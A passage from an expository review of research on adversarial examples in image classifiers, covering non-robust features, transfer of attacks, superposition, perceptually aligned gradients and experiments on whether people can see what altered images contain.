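Their example of such copying shows that predictive patterns can be visible to people. A moderately good network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on that label learns to associate green with "frog", which often gives the right answer. Anyone can see the green background, but adding more green would not make the horse look more like a frog.

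### Pictures matched to a network's features

In their other main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. For each training picture $x$, say of a dog, they took an unrelated photograph and changed it by gradient descent to solve

$$\min_{x_r}\;\lVert g(x_r)-g(x)\rVert_2$$

where $g$ gives the activity in the last layer before the logits of a robust network. The result $x_r$ produces nearly the same activity as the dog picture, and it gets the label "dog". Anything the robust network ignores is left over from the unrelated photograph and so should not predict the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network. They then trained new networks in the ordinary way on each set and attacked them with PGD.

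| Training | Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures matched on a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures matched on a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

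Ordinary training, without attacks, on the pictures from the robust network produced a partly robust classifier, which is evidence that part of the weakness to attacks comes from the data. The pictures from the standard network tended to look like the unrelated photographs they started from, yet a network trained on them classified 87.7% of real photographs correctly. A picture can therefore closely match a dog in the features a standard network uses while looking like something else to people.

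The gain in robustness is smaller than the table suggests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) repeats the test with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, and reports 18.9% accuracy at the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A network trained with labels on another version of the robust pictures kept only a few per cent accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The paper concludes that weaknesses in the data are only part of the cause and networks also need something like adversarial training to become robust.

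### Why alterations made for one network fool another

An image altered to fool one network often fools others too. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to non-robust features that networks trained on similar photographs are likely to share.

To test this, they made a fixed-relabelling set with one network design, ResNet-50, and trained five designs on it. A design that learns well from this set is presumably good at picking up the features that ResNet-50 uses, so pictures altered to fool ResNet-50 should also be more likely to fool ordinary networks of that design. The five designs followed this pattern. Five points are weak evidence of a correlation, and a design could score high on both measures for other reasons, but the prediction was specific and could have failed.

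Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, approached it from the other side and built alterations that should not carry over. He trained one target network and ten others on CIFAR-10. At each step he changed the picture to make the target network choose the new class and, at the same time, to keep the ten others on the correct class:

$$x_{k+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_\epsilon\Big(x_k-\alpha\,\nabla_x\big[L(f,x_k,t)+\tfrac{1}{10}\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x_k,y)\big]\Big)$$

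Here $f$ is the target network, the $f_i$ are the ten others, $t$ is the new class and $y$ the correct one. Any pattern that all eleven networks associate with the new class raises the loss of the ten, so the search has to find a pattern specific to $f$. The pictures fooled the target network about 99% of the time, nearly as often as ordinary PGD. He then tested them on a network that was not used in the search and repeated the fixed-relabelling experiment with them.

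| Alteration | Fools a new network | Fixed relabelling: accuracy for correct classes | Fixed relabelling: accuracy for shifted classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary PGD, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's method, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The fresh network learned almost nothing about real photographs from Nakkiran's altered images. Instead, it learned to match the visible animals to their shifted labels. Changes within the same size limit can therefore make a network choose "cat" either by adding patterns that real cats share or by exploiting a bug. Nakkiran suggests that ordinary PGD steps do some of both.

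He also built a dataset with no fragile patterns for a network to learn. The pictures are all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% have the wrong label. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a simple classifier can withstand shifts of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But when Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, a shift of 0.01 changed its answer on almost all test pictures. Stopping the training after one pass through the data gave a robust network, which shows that the weakness here came from fitting the wrong labels.

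Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not all, so removing bugs would not be enough to make networks robust. The original paper says the same in a footnote. They added that Nakkiran's pictures fit their account of transfer, because pictures that did not fool other networks also did not teach them anything. Their reply seems right, and it makes the dispute narrower than the papers' titles suggest.

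Their answer to the leakage worry is weaker. They argued that if PGD added only a trace of useful features, the fresh network would have relied mostly on the visible animals, whereas their own networks relied more on the faint patterns, by 43.7% to 16.2%. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with ordinary PGD, the gap was much smaller for the ℓ2 budget and reversed for the ℓ∞ budget, 23.7% to 40.4%. He used larger changes and only 10 steps, so the runs are not directly comparable, but how much a fresh network relies on the faint patterns evidently depends on the method used to make the pictures.

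### Features that help with only one kind of learning

All of these networks learned from labelled pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* tests whether non-robust features help networks that learn in other ways. The researchers used the feature-matching procedure to build robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, and trained networks on each version by four methods. One method used labels. The other three trained networks without labels to recognise two altered copies of the same picture as related (contrastive learning), to fill in hidden patches, or to remove added noise (the method behind diffusion image generators). The researchers then fitted a simple linear classifier to what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on ordinary photographs.

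This ratio was at least 0.791 for every method with the robust pictures. With the non-robust pictures, learning with labels still worked well, but the ratio fell to 0.433 for contrastive learning and 0.307 for the worst of the four methods. The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

This result limits the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but does not overturn it. They defined a useful feature as one that predicts the label, and non-robust features also did so in the new experiments. A faint pattern that only helps tell cats from dogs is of little use for filling in missing patches, so a patch-filling method's failure to learn from such patterns is weak evidence that they carry no information. The experiments also used the feature-matched pictures, not the relabelled ones, in which the visible features point to the wrong class. But the result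 is evidence against treating non-robust features as a hidden part of what makes a cat look like a cat, since such features should help with more than one task.

The same study found that pictures altered to fool one network trained with labels also fooled other label-trained networks, even ones with quite different designs. The pictures seldom fooled networks trained by another method, even when the design was the same. A held-out judge trained by another method should therefore catch some exploitation that a judge trained on the same labels would miss.

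### Features that share directions inside the network

Relabelling experiments show what another network can learn from the added patterns, but not why the original network responds to them so strongly. One proposed explanation is superposition, which treats each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activity. ResNet-18, a common design, computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from a layer of 512 numbers. A space of 512 dimensions has room for at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, so some of the 1,000 class directions must overlap.

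If $\mathbf{h}$ is the layer's activity, $\mathbf{v}_j$ the direction of feature $j$ (of length 1) and $a_j$ the strength of that feature in the picture, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

$$\mathbf{v}_j^\top\mathbf{h}=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j^\top\mathbf{v}_i)$$

The sum is interference from other features. It stays small in an ordinary photograph, where most features are absent, but ascent can make it large. If 100 other features each overlap with the "dog" direction by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.2 adds 1 to the "dog" reading, as much as a dog feature of strength 1 would, even with no dog in the picture. This is the earlier adding-up argument applied inside the network. Interference would also explain why the changes look like noise, since they would be traces of many features unrelated to dogs.

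Besides their small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis examined ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, some standard and some robust. Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in such a network, so they measured it indirectly with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rebuild a layer's activity from a few features on a long list. They expected the autoencoders to do worse where more features overlap, and the autoencoders did better on the more robust networks. In the last stage of a network, unaltered pictures activated 126 features on average. A one-step attack raised the number only to 128, while PGD raised it to 351. The increase under PGD is consistent with an attack that works through interference, but unusual pictures might activate many features for other reasons.

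Gorton and Lewis also suggest that the relabelling result occurs because the alterations contain interfering combinations of useful features, which another network can learn from. They did not test this explanation, and it seems to require that different networks have similar overlaps between features.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, investigated when that happens. They made up data in which each input contains a certain amount of evidence for each class, and the correct answer is the class with the most. They could therefore recompute the correct answer after any change, with no need for human judgement. Their networks had to squeeze the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. For these linear networks, the best change for raising class $k$ over class $j$ is

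$$\boldsymbol\delta\;\propto\;\mathbf{W}_e^\top(\mathbf{w}_k-\mathbf{w}_j)$$

where $\mathbf{W}_e$ maps the input to the narrow layer and $\mathbf{w}_k$ and $\mathbf{w}_j$ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The changes that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 would be a perfect match. As the arrangement of features in two networks became more alike, the share of attacks that carried over from one to the other rose from 5% to 98%. That arrangement depended on which features occurred together in the training data, which would explain why networks trained on similar photographs share weaknesses. The researchers also found the predicted structure in attacks on image classifiers, most of which they had built with a narrow layer before the logits.

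In a linear network, the formula is just the gradient that PGD follows, whether or not any features overlap, so the close match to it is limited evidence about superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly notes in its review of the evidence that the formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of the weakness, and warns of untested confounds in the measure that Gorton and Lewis used. The transfer result is stronger evidence, because the researchers varied the arrangement of features and observed the effect. Even so, Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, and say that it is not necessary.

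*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this account with the one based on non-robust features. It proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. Consistent with this, the features that networks dropped had more interference on average than those they kept. The most direct test used artificial data in which the researchers chose which features would be robust. For photographs, researchers have to infer this from the behaviour of trained networks.

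## Inspecting the images that score ascent produces

The relabelling experiments used budgets so small that people could barely see the changes. With a larger budget, or no limit, ascent changes a picture enough for people to see what it has added, and researchers have been inspecting the results since 2013. The results depended on the classifier, but also on the starting image and any extra constraints the researchers imposed.

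### Class images from standard networks

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to draw what an ImageNet classifier had learned about each of its 1,000 classes. They looked for the picture $I$ that solves

$$\arg\max_I\; S_c(I)-\lambda\lVert I\rVert_2^2$$

where $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty. They measured colours from the average training picture, so the ascent started at that average and the penalty pulled the result back towards it. They also tried raising the probability instead, and got less distinct pictures. The images they made from the logit contain recognisable parts of objects, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, sometimes repeated across the picture.

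Nguyen and colleagues repeated the procedure a year later to make some of their fooling images, but used the probability and left out the penalty. The switch to the probability may explain part of the difference in results. But when they added a penalty, the pictures became easier to recognise and the network's confidence fell slightly, so the highest-scoring pictures were not the most recognisable.

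They also searched without gradients, using an evolutionary algorithm that made random changes to pictures and kept the highest-scoring picture for each class. One version changed the pixels directly and reached a median confidence of only 21.6% after 20,000 rounds. The other changed a formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to give symmetrical, repetitive patterns. It reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 rounds. People would not have named the objects in these pictures, but could often see the connection once told the class. For example, the "starfish" picture has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" picture has red stitching on white.

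The same kind of formula can draw recognisable things. On the website Picbreeder, visitors evolve pictures by picking the ones they like, and some of the results clearly look like objects. The ImageNet network's first answer for these was often related to the name the visitor had given. So the search could have reached recognisable pictures, and the network could classify some of them sensibly, but selecting for the network's score led elsewhere. (The comparison is loose, since Picbreeder's visitors were not working through a list of ImageNet classes.)

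### What an image prior adds

Researchers who wanted legible pictures of what a network had learned, a field called *feature visualisation*, responded by adding an *image prior*, a constraint that keeps the optimised picture close to natural ones. A smoothness penalty lowers the objective whenever neighbouring pixels differ, which makes grain expensive. Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the picture a little before each step, so that only patterns which raise the logit in many positions build up. A learned prior goes further. It uses a generator $G$, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers $w$ into a natural-looking picture, and ascent then changes the list instead of the pixels:

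$$\max_w\; z_t\big(G(w)\big)$$

An image prior helps because it approximates $\log p(x)$, the term that Bayes' rule divides out of a classifier's answer. But a picture made with a prior is much weaker evidence about the classifier. If the generator can draw only natural-looking pictures, then the fur, the eyes and the lighting all come from the generator, and the classifier only has to pick out the dogs. Picking one class out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, far less information than drawing a dog. Such a system could produce a beautiful dog even if the classifier's gradient, applied directly to the pixels, would have added only grain. Isolating the classifier's contribution requires dropping the prior, or keeping it fixed while changing the classifier.

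### Robust networks without a generator

Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2018 that people can interpret the gradients of robust networks much more easily than those of standard ones, and that robust networks' features give clean transitions between classes. Researchers call this property *perceptually aligned gradients*, meaning that following the gradient towards a class adds features that people associate with that class.

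Santurkar and colleagues then tried to do without the usual priors. They trained a single robust ResNet-50 on each dataset and used ascent on its class scores to generate pictures, fill in missing patches, turn horses into zebras and sharpen blurry photographs. They trained the ImageNet network against ℓ2 changes of up to 3, and generated pictures by allowing changes of up to 40 over 60 steps. The network classified only 45% of photographs correctly, but a random selection of the generated pictures shows recognisable objects from a wide range of classes.

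The starting point still acted as a kind of prior. Each seed was a random draw from a normal distribution fitted to shrunken copies of the target class's photographs, so it had the right colours in roughly the right places before ascent began. Another demonstration in the same paper started from photographs of other classes, which gave no such help. But the image could move up to a distance of 300 from its starting photograph, more than twice the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, so the limit did little to keep the result close to the original.

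Kaur and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. They ran ascent at an ℓ2 budget of 40 on a standard network, an adversarially trained one and a third kind, which gets its robustness from averaging over noisy copies of the picture, a method called *randomised smoothing*. On this network, the ascent climbs

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[z_t(x+\nu)\big]$$

where $\nu$ is the noise and $\sigma$ its strength, and they approximated the average with 20 noisy copies at each step. The standard network's pictures contained no coherent features of the target class, while the pictures from both robust networks did. For the standard and smoothed networks, they also showed results for starting photographs and target classes chosen at random. A random photograph gives no hint of a random target, so the difference must come from the networks and the way they average.

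Averaging over noisy copies might make any network's pictures legible, because it is much like the random transformations used as an image prior. The experiment does not completely rule this out, but the network inside the average had also been trained on noisy pictures, and the adversarially trained network gave similar results without averaging.

The pictures often lacked overall coherence. A "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes, much like the repeated fox ears of 2013. With the noise level $\sigma$ at 0.25, ascent scattered features of the class around the picture, while with $\sigma$ at 1 it tended to produce a single object. The noisier network, which produced the better object, is more robust but less accurate as a classifier.

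Ascent on a robust network sometimes adds clearly visible features that aren't part of the object. Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier on only horses and zebras, with an ℓ∞ budget. It seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, and ascent towards "horse" failed to turn zebras into plausible horses. A version trained with an ℓ2 budget did better. Robust training limits how much a small change can move the score, but it doesn't stop a network from relying on the background when the background predicts the class.

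They also tried to grade the generated pictures by computer. The Inception Score uses a separate classifier, and is high when that classifier gives confident answers that vary from picture to picture. Their ImageNet pictures scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then the leading image generator. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares generated pictures with real ones, and lower is better. It was 36.0 for their pictures and 7.4 for BigGAN's. They explained their high Inception Score by saying that alterations made for one network also raise the confidence of others. If they are right, the ascent had partly exploited the separate classifier, even though it wasn't used in the ascent and people could recognise the pictures.

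### Why robustness might make gradients legible

Tsipras and colleagues explained this by invariance. After adversarial training, a network can no longer use patterns that small changes can reverse, and the patterns it can still use are more likely to be visible. In the earlier worked example, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 can cancel every faint feature but can only reduce the visible one, the snout, from 2 to 1.95. A classifier trained against that attacker would give all its weight to the snout.

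Noise can have a related effect, as the version of the example with less varied faint features shows. There each faint feature had a standard deviation of 0.1 and a gradient of 10, against 4 for the snout. If training adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every feature, the variances rise by 0.25, and the gradients (twice the class average divided by the variance) become

$$\frac{2\times0.05}{0.01+0.25}\approx0.38\qquad\qquad\frac{2\times2}{1+0.25}=3.2$$

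Each faint feature now counts for about an eighth as much as the snout, instead of two and a half times as much, but 10,000 faint features together still outweigh one snout. Under ℓ2 ascent, the snout's share of the gain rises from about 0.0016% to 0.7%, so noise of this strength makes much more of the gain visible but still leaves most of it invisible. Training a linear classifier against ℓ2 attacks has an effect of the same form, as if it added a constant to every variance.

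Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, take this idea to its limit. They treat natural images as lying on a thin surface, or *manifold*, within the space of all possible pictures. Small movements along the surface lead to other natural images, and movements off it lead to pictures that no camera would take. A network is *off-manifold robust* if its output responds much less to noise that leaves the surface than to noise in general. For very small noise, the change in output is just the gradient multiplied by the noise, which gives

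$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big]^2}{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+u)-f(x)\big]^2}\;\approx\;\frac{\lVert\nabla_{\text{off}}f\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}$$

where $u$ is the noise, $u_{\text{off}}$ is the part of it that leaves the surface, and $\nabla_{\text{off}}f$ is the corresponding part of the gradient. Off-manifold robustness and a gradient that stays along the surface are therefore the same property described in two ways.

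Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust training produces this property, even though its penalties treat all directions alike. They reason that a network has to respond to some changes along the surface, because real cats and dogs differ along it. Responding to changes off the surface doesn't improve the network's accuracy on the training pictures, so a penalty on the gradient can remove that response without lowering that accuracy.

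They tested this with ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 to many levels of robustness. To estimate the surface, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and rebuilds them. As robustness increased, the networks responded less to off-surface noise, while their response along the surface stayed about the same. Past a certain point, the response along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply with it. The gradients looked most natural, by an automatic measure, at an intermediate level of robustness. This peak fits the off-manifold account. The invariance account also predicts a peak, since a network trained to ignore changes that people notice would lose visible features as well.

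However, their measure of how natural a gradient looks compares the network's gradient with the gradient of $\log p(x\mid y)$, estimated by a diffusion image generator. By Bayes' rule, that target is the ideal classifier's gradient plus the gradient of $\log p(x)$, which points towards natural pictures of any kind. A network's gradient could therefore score well on the measure without pointing towards the right class. The comparison also relies on the internal activity of AlexNet, an image classifier, rather than on people's judgments.

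The relabelling results raise another difficulty for the off-manifold account. If some of the faint patterns that ascent adds also occur in real photographs and help to classify them, then strictly speaking those patterns lie along the surface, and removing them does lower accuracy. The account therefore applies more directly to bugs than to non-robust features. It can cover both if "off the surface" includes directions in which photographs vary only slightly. An autoencoder probably treats those directions that way, because it has to leave out some detail when it compresses an image. With this broader definition, though, the account is much the same as the calculation with noise above.

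Srinivas and colleagues divide each picture into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which does not. They propose that people find gradients meaningful when they stay within the signal. If horses usually appear under blue sky in the data, the sky is part of the signal. Adding blue sky to a picture of a zebra follows the class information and looks natural, but doesn't make the zebra look like a horse. This is a problem for any account that equates natural-looking gradients with meaningful ones. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that with many varied classes, backgrounds can carry class information too, so there may be no distractor at all.

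Another explanation concerns the information a network keeps about an image. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, describe robust training as a prior on the features a network learns, and report that one can approximately reconstruct a picture from a robust network's internal activity. *MAGIC* (2022), a paper on image synthesis, contrasts this view with the conjecture that adversarial training keeps gradients near the surface of natural images. The two explanations are compatible, but a network that keeps enough information to rebuild a picture needn't have a "dog" logit that depends on that information in a sensible way, so the explanation based on stored information is less informative about ascent on a class score.

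### Training for aligned gradients directly

If robustness brings legible gradients, training for legible gradients might bring robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by adding a term to the ordinary training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L(x,y)+\lambda\sum_{t}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x z_t(x),\,g(x,t)\big)\Big)$$

Here $g(x,t)$ is a direction that should make picture $x$ look more like class $t$, and the cosine is 1 when the network's gradient points the same way. The network never trains on altered pictures. The experiments used four choices of $g$. Three point from $x$ to an arbitrary photograph of class $t$, to the average of all that class's photographs, or to the most similar photograph in a sample. The fourth uses diffusion models to estimate $\nabla\log p(x\mid y)-\nabla\log p(x)$, which by Bayes' rule is the right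 gradient for a classifier.

| Training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | Under attack, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients towards one photograph | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Gradients towards the most similar photograph | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
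| Gradients from diffusion models | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Every version made the network much more robust than ordinary training did. Strengthening the new term increased robustness further, and Ganz and colleagues judged that it also made the altered pictures look more like their targets.

The cruder targets make it less clear what caused the improvement. In the one-photograph version, the "cat" gradient of every picture has to point towards the same cat. This is an odd way to make a particular picture more catlike, yet it worked about as well as the class average. All three photograph-based targets are differences between pictures, which consist mainly of broad patches of light and colour. Steering the network away from grain might therefore matter more than showing it what a cat looks like. Results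 with a vision transformer, a different network design, count against this explanation. With that network, the photograph-based targets gave only 14% to 15% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack, while the diffusion models gave 61%, compared with 43% from ℓ2 adversarial training.

### Ascent at several resolutions

Work by Stanislav Fort and co-authors in 2024 and 2025 obtained recognisable pictures from networks that had no adversarial training. Instead of changing each pixel separately, they wrote the change as a sum of patterns at many resolutions and ran ascent on all of them at once:

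$$\delta=\sum_r U_r(P_r)$$

where $P_r$ is a pattern of $r$ by $r$ pixels and $U_r$ enlarges it to the size of the picture. They also applied small random shifts and noise during the ascent.

In a 224-by-224-pixel image, each cell of a 7-by-7 pattern covers 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in all, and the cell's gradient is the sum of theirs. If the pixel gradients have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the sum is about 32 times the typical size of one. If they all have the same sign, it is 1,024 times that size. The coarse patterns therefore respond much more to broad changes than to grain, so the method works as an image prior even though it has no penalty term.

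In 2025 they used this method on CLIP and got recognisable pictures of what the captions described, whereas the pixel-by-pixel ascent of Salvatore and his co-authors had produced only what looked like noise. Unlike a generator trained on photographs, a sum of enlarged patterns contains no information about bedrooms or dogs, so the recognisable content must have come from CLIP. Standard networks evidently respond to features that people can see, but pixel-by-pixel ascent tends to miss them because grain raises the score faster. So even within one network, how much of a score gain people can see depends on how the ascent changes the image.

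The 2024 work also proposed defending classifiers by training them on stacks of noisy copies of each picture at several resolutions and combining the predictions of their intermediate layers. These classifiers seemed to resist attacks well, and attacks on them produced changes that resembled the target class, which seemed to be independent evidence of robustness. When other researchers re-tested the defence later that year with attacks adapted to it, most of the reported robustness disappeared. The random noise and the way the defence combined predictions had made useful gradients hard to find. Legible ascent pictures therefore don't prove that a network is robust, despite the correlation that Ganz and colleagues found.

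### The limits of inspection

Most of these findings are based on researchers looking at their own pictures. Ganz and colleagues wrote that there was no quantitative measure of perceptual alignment and that countless different gradients could be equally good. In a 2020 review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues treated the idea that robust networks represent images in a more human way as unconfirmed, while noting that much research already relied on it. Santurkar and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues both selected pictures at random, which prevents researchers from showing only their best ones, but readers still see the label printed beside each picture. As the fooling images showed, a reader who knows that a picture is meant to be a starfish will find orange arms in it more easily than one who has to say what it is.

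People can also recognise the target class in an image without seeing most of what raised the score, as the worked example showed. An image made at a budget of 40 or 300 doesn't show what the first small steps of ascent added.

These pictures also don't usually show whether ascent can improve an image that already belongs to the class. Nearly all the runs started from something else, so any recognisable dog was a success. One exception is the sharpening task, in which Santurkar and colleagues shrank photographs to an eighth of their size, enlarged them again and raised the score of the true class. They could then compare the results with the originals. The sharpened pictures looked much crisper than ones enlarged by ordinary interpolation, especially around the object. But their average signal-to-noise ratio was 21.53 decibels, against 21.30 for interpolation, so their squared pixel error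 was only about 5% smaller. Pixel error is a poor guide to what people see, so the crisper animals may have been easier to recognise, but the researchers didn't ask viewers to name them.

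## People judging images altered by standard networks

Several groups have shown pictures optimised against standard networks to people who didn't know the network's answer. In most of these experiments, people agreed with the network more often than chance. The margin was usually small and varied a great deal with the pictures and the question.

### Brief glimpses of altered photographs

With unlimited time, people call a photograph of a cat "cat" no matter what faint pattern is added to it. So Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made the task hard enough to produce mistakes. They altered photographs from three pairs of classes (cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, broccoli and cabbages) to raise the score of the other class in the pair. No pixel value could change by more than 32 brightness levels out of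 255 (the ℓ∞ budget), which is enough for people to notice. Each of 38 participants saw a picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast random patterns, and then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

Any noise might cause mistakes, so as a control the researchers also turned each change upside down before adding it to the photograph. This keeps the amount and texture of the noise but breaks its match with the picture. Two networks that weren't used to create the changes misclassified 57% to 89% of pictures with the upright changes, while the upside-down ones altered those networks' answers on fewer than 1.5%. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the unaltered ones, and 22 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the upside-down control. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence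 both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) republished the experiment with further analysis and reported that errors rose 4 to 9 percentage points over the control.

More errors on cats could mean only that the cats had become harder to see. In another condition, participants saw a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, altered towards either "cat" or "dog" with a budget of 40, and still had to choose one of those two answers. They chose the target class more than half the time, both for this pair and for the other two. Noise that only hid the aeroplane would not favour one wrong answer over the other, so this result is better evidence that the changes contained some features of the target class.

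Some of the extra errors on cats and dogs probably came from hiding parts of the animal. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time with those pictures, they misclassified 13.5% of the altered ones and 8.9% of the controls. The researchers acknowledge that changes this large may cover parts of the animal that people need to see. The upside-down changes in the controls would tend to miss those parts.

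### Why attack several networks at once?

Elsayed and colleagues did not optimise against one network. They used ten, all trained on ImageNet, and looked for changes that would move the ten together. Suppose that network $i$'s gradient towards "dog" is $s+n_i$, where $s$ is a part that all the networks share and $n_i$ is a part of its own, pointing in a random direction. Averaging the logits of $K$ networks leaves $s$ as it is, while the separate parts mostly cancel. For a small ℓ2 step up the average logit, the share of the gain that comes from the common part is then about

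$$\frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{\lVert s\rVert^2+\lVert n\rVert^2/K}$$

where $\lVert n\rVert$ is the typical length of a network's own part. If that part is three times as long as the common one, the common share is 10% with one network, 40% with six and 53% with ten.

A quirk of one network's weights can't be part of what people see in dogs, so averaging out such quirks should leave a larger proportion of patterns that people might share. But $s$ also contains any non-robust features that all ten networks learned from the same photographs, and averaging doesn't remove those. Elsayed and colleagues offered one illustration of an effect of ensemble size on people, using a cat photograph that already looked rather like a dog. The altered versions looked progressively less doglike as the number of networks fell from ten to one. They did not use this picture in the experiment.

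They also put a layer in front of each network that blurs the picture towards its edges, as the eye does away from the centre of gaze, and suspected that this mattered too. Veerabadran and colleagues later found no reliably strong increase in people's bias from adding the layer.

### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used pictures that other researchers had made without considering human vision. Many were the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 online participants. In most of them, they told people that a machine had labeled each picture, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to guess the label. The pictures stayed on the screen until people responded.

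People chose the network's label 74% of the time when the alternative was a label picked at random from the other pictures. Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the percentage of participants who beat chance, which was between 81% and 98% in every experiment. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, recalculated the results as the average percentage of pictures on which people and the network agreed.

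| Pictures and choice | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images: network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images: guess the label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images like television static: match a label to one of eight | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
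| Altered handwritten digits: nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects with an altered texture: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most when there are many labels. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a guesser matches the network once on average, so two matches were enough to count someone as above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that, by this rule, 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing with the network. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the network on even half of the pictures. Average agreement was still almost five times the chance rate, so people weren't only guessing.

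Some of the pictures clearly show the object, such as the chain-link fence in the one that the network called "chainlink fence". But on 21 of the 48 pictures, people agreed with the network no more often than chance. Many of the rest have a feature that fits the network's label and several others, so how often people agree depends largely on which labels they are offered. Zhou and Firestone had recognised this problem, since people may prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob just because bagels are that colour. They compared the network's first and second choices to address this. Dujmović and colleagues objected that a network with over 99% confidence in its first choice gives almost none to its second, so the second needn't be the label that people find most tempting.

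They chose ten of the pictures and found alternative labels that matched each one's visible features. For example, the network classified a picture containing a fluorescent orange curve as a volcano with high confidence, and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". When 100 people chose among four such labels, they picked the network's label 28.5% of the time, where chance is 25%. Another 100 people, who saw random alternatives, picked it 49.8% of the time. Tempting alternatives lower agreement and random ones raise it, so neither figure is a neutral measure. The difference does show that the pictures helped people rule out some labels but not settle on one, whereas the network scored its label above all 999 others.

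In a further experiment, Dujmović and colleagues had 100 people pick the most and least typical of five fooling images for each of the ten classes. Other participants then chose between the network's label and random alternatives. They agreed with the network well above chance on the most typical images and significantly below chance on the least typical, though the networks were equally confident about both. At the top of the score's range, confidence evidently did not track how much an image looked like the class to people.

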